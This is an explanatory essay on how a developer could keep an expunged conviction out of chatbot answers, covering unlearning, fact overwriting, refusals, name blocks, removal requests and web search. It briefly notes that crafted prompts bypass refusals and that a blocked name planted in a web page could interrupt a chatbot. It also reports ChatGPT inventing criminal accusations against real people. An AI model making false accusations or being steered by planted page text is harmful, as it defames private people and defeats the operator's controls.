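If a court expunges Marrowby's record after training, the developer needs a method that works on a finished model. Retraining without her documents is the most reliable option, but it is far too expensive to do for one person's record. Approximate unlearning instead trains the model a little further so that it predicts the unwanted text badly, while training on other text is supposed to preserve everything else the model learned.

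*Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ways unlearning fails. A reworded question can bring the erased fact back, as can further training on related text or storing the model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Unlearning can also damage related facts. When researchers applied three unlearning methods to a model with planted biographies, each also weakened its memory of similar biographies it was meant to keep. Erasing Marrowby's theft might therefore weaken what the model has learned about other people's cases.

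Proving that unlearning worked is also hard. A common test checks whether the model treats the deleted text like text it never trained on. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) warns that a model can pass without forgetting anything if the comparison texts are badly chosen, and checks the test against models retrained without the data. Such retraining is practical for fine-tuning, a short later stage of training, but for pretraining it would mean repeating the stage that takes the most computation. Marrowby could not check for herself either, because the audit that *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes requires both the original model and the altered one, and only the developer has both.

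Ha and colleagues propose overwriting a personal fact instead of erasing it. Their tool, Whiteout, trains the model on about ten invented examples that give the person a false birthday, e-mail address or home address. In tests on seven models, this kept the true information out of the answers and hardly affected the models' other abilities.

Replacing a birthday with a false one is harmless, but replacing a conviction with another offence would make a new false accusation. The best substitute is "Tessa Marrowby has no criminal record", which is accurate after an expungement. However, Ha and colleagues did not test convictions, and such a sentence might strengthen the link between her name and crime.

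Another design keeps facts out of the model's weights. The models in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) look facts up in an external database, so whoever runs the database can delete an entry without retraining. They must also find and delete other wordings of the same fact, such as "fined for taking goods from her employer". Developers must choose this design before pretraining, so it can't fix an existing model.

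### When removing one person exposes another

Even complete retraining can have side effects. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on text containing e-mail addresses that each occurred once. They sent it 25,000 prompts, removed from the training text every address it produced, and repeated the fine-tuning. The new model produced addresses that the first had not. It took four rounds before the same prompts produced no more addresses.

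Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To rule out chance, the researchers retrained five models without removing anything, and these revealed fewer addresses than the models trained after a removal. The model had already been close to producing the newly exposed addresses.

Removing personal data at scale can still help. In a related experiment, a model trained on all the e-mail addresses produced 283 of them, while one trained on half produced only 57, though the removal may have left a few people worse off. The experiments covered only e-mail addresses and fine-tuning, and nobody has shown the same effect for names and crimes in pretraining.

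The finding applies to replacing names too, because every name detector misses some people. After any large removal, the developer should test the new model on people whose names remain as well as those it meant to protect. *ICCU* (2026) notes that updating a model for every request is impractical, so developers are likely to make such changes in batches. Marrowby might have to wait months for the next one.

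### Refusals

A developer can also leave the fact in the weights and train the model not to state it. In an earlier version of its training notice, Anthropic says it trains Claude not to repeat personal data from its training text, particularly about people who are not public figures, even if a user asks for it. Ha and colleagues warn that users can get around such refusals with carefully written prompts, but an employer who types a name into a chatbot is unlikely to try that.

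Unlike the training methods, refusals can also stop accusations that have no source in the corpus. But a refusal rule has to apply to the answer as well as the question. Holmen only asked ChatGPT who he was, so a rule about questions on criminal records would not have helped him. A filter that checks finished answers for accusations against private people might have helped.

A refusal can also reveal a conviction, as "I can't discuss Tessa Marrowby's conviction" does. The model should give the same reply about every private person, whether or not it has learned anything about them.

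A refusal rule can also work from a list of deletion requests. *CURaTE* (2026) describes a system that stores each request, compares new questions with the stored requests, and refuses to answer those that are similar enough. Requests take effect at once without changing the model's weights, which avoids the damage that repeated unlearning causes. But the developer must keep a list of the facts that people most want to hide, and protect it from leaks.

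### The "David Mayer" block

The crudest filter stops a chatbot from writing a particular name. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answer and showed an error message when it reached the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. ChatGPT could soon write it again.

Users found other names with the same effect, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. Both had complained publicly about false accusations by ChatGPT. It had said that Hood went to prison over a bribery scandal that he had in fact helped to expose, and it had cited a nonexistent newspaper article accusing Turley of sexual harassment. Blocking their names was probably a quick way to stop ChatGPT from repeating such claims.

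Such a block stops false accusations, whatever their cause, but it affects everyone with the same name. If OpenAI blocked "Tessa Marrowby", the teacher who shares that name could not get help with her own CV. An employer who saw an answer stop at the name would wonder why and might investigate further. A block on the exact name would also miss "T. Marrowby". Anyone who knew a blocked name could also put it in a web page to interrupt a chatbot quoting the page.

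### Asking for removal

The large developers all let people make requests about their data, but OpenAI explains its process in the most detail. Under OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone, with or without an account, can ask that ChatGPT stop giving information about them that is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. If OpenAI grants the request, it promises to keep the information out of ChatGPT's answers, which is different from deleting it from the model's weights.

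OpenAI decides case by case whether to remove information about criminal convictions, and no single factor is decisive. It looks at how much time has passed, whether the information reflects the outcome of the proceedings, and whether the public still has an interest in it. A court decision that clarifies the position can favor removal, so Marrowby's expungement order should help her, as should her being a private individual and the harm to her job prospects. But OpenAI also considers whether information helps users assess someone's professional services, which could count against her because she stole from a pharmacy while working in one.

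The form asks for proof of identity, detailed reasons and links to ChatGPT conversations that contain the information. The links are the hardest for her to provide. She can't see what ChatGPT told an employer, and she may get a different answer when she asks the same question, so she may never find out that she has a reason to complain.

Anthropic accepts requests about personal data in its training material, including data from public websites. *How do you use personal data in model training* says that the company makes every effort to respond, but that data rights are limited and acting on them in its training data is complex. Google's notice for its Gemini apps, updated in August 2026, has sections on removing content, objecting to data processing and correcting inaccurate answers. Correction could help someone like Holmen, but Marrowby's conviction is accurate, so she would have to object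 or ask for removal.

Search engines have more experience with removal requests. According to Staufer, Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove web addresses from its results under Europe's right to be forgotten, and 84% come from private individuals. People can look themselves up on a search engine and copy the address they want removed, but a chatbot has no list of results for them to check.

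The people most likely to use a chatbot's removal form are therefore those who have already seen the chatbot falsely accuse them, or who have lawyers. Someone who really was convicted has to describe the conviction to a technology company and attach an identity document, which will put many people off.

### What web search changes

Many assistants now search the web before they answer. The model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and software adds text from those pages to the prompt. If Marrowby's article is still online, the assistant can report her conviction even if no document in its training corpus named her. Neither training nor unlearning can prevent this.

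The surest remedy is for the newspaper to remove her name, though American expungement laws generally don't require it to. In Europe, she can ask Google to delist the article. Staufer reports approval rates of 48% to 97% for a group of sensitive categories that includes crime, but only 3% to 34% for another that includes wrongdoing. A theft at work could fall under either group.

Delisting also leaves the page online and hides it only from searches that contain the person's name. This gap matters more for assistants than for people. If an employer pastes Marrowby's application into an assistant, the assistant might search for the pharmacy and the year instead of the name, and that search could still return the article.

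OpenAI asks people who request a removal for the web addresses that ChatGPT cited, so removals can apparently cover answers based on search. It warns that these removals don't affect search engines or other websites, and it doesn't say whether ChatGPT leaves out pages that a search engine has delisted. It also doesn't describe any automatic check for expunged records. The person making the request has to supply the evidence, and OpenAI says it cannot independently investigate disputed facts.

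A model can still refuse to name someone after a web search, but the record of the search may reveal the name. When Wen and Li told models with web search to protect the privacy of the people in anonymized interviews, the average share of people the models identified fell from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it. Anyone with access to the search log could read the name there, and a product that displays its sources might show the user the page where the model found it.

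A developer could also run its name detector on fetched pages before passing them to the model. This would take little compute, since an answer draws on only a few pages. But if a search for "Tessa Marrowby" returned a story about "Defendant A", the model could easily infer that they were the same person. To prevent this, the software would have to withhold the whole page, even from a reporter researching the trial.

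### The methods compared

The table applies to a private person with a true but old conviction, except for the column on false accusations. "Retrieval" means finding the conviction through web search.

| Method | Stops recall from the weights? | Stops retrieval? | Reduces false accusations? | Can follow an expungement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing names | Mostly, where the software finds the name | No | Some, mainly between people who share a name | At the next training run, if the name is still there |
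| Removing duplicates | Partly, but separately written reports remain | No | Little | No |
| Goldfish loss | Stops recitation, not facts | No | No evidence that it does | No |
| Differential privacy | Largely, along with many useful facts | No | No, and it may add some | Only by retraining |
| Unlearning or overwriting | Partly, and the fact may return | No | Possibly, for a known false claim | Yes, but success is hard to prove |
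| Facts in a database | Mostly, if all versions of the fact are there | No | Untested | Yes, by deleting every version |
| Refusals | No, but they hide the answer | No, but they can hide the result | Yes, if they cover the model's own accusations | Not needed if they cover all private people |
| Name blocks | No, but they hide the name | No, but they hide the name | Yes, for the names on the list | Yes, quickly |
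| Requests to a developer | Usually only hide the answer | In that developer's assistant, perhaps | Yes, for people who ask | Yes, if the person asks and the developer agrees |
| Search-engine delisting | No | Partly, for searches that include the name | Only if a page caused the error | Yes, if the person asks and the search engine agrees |
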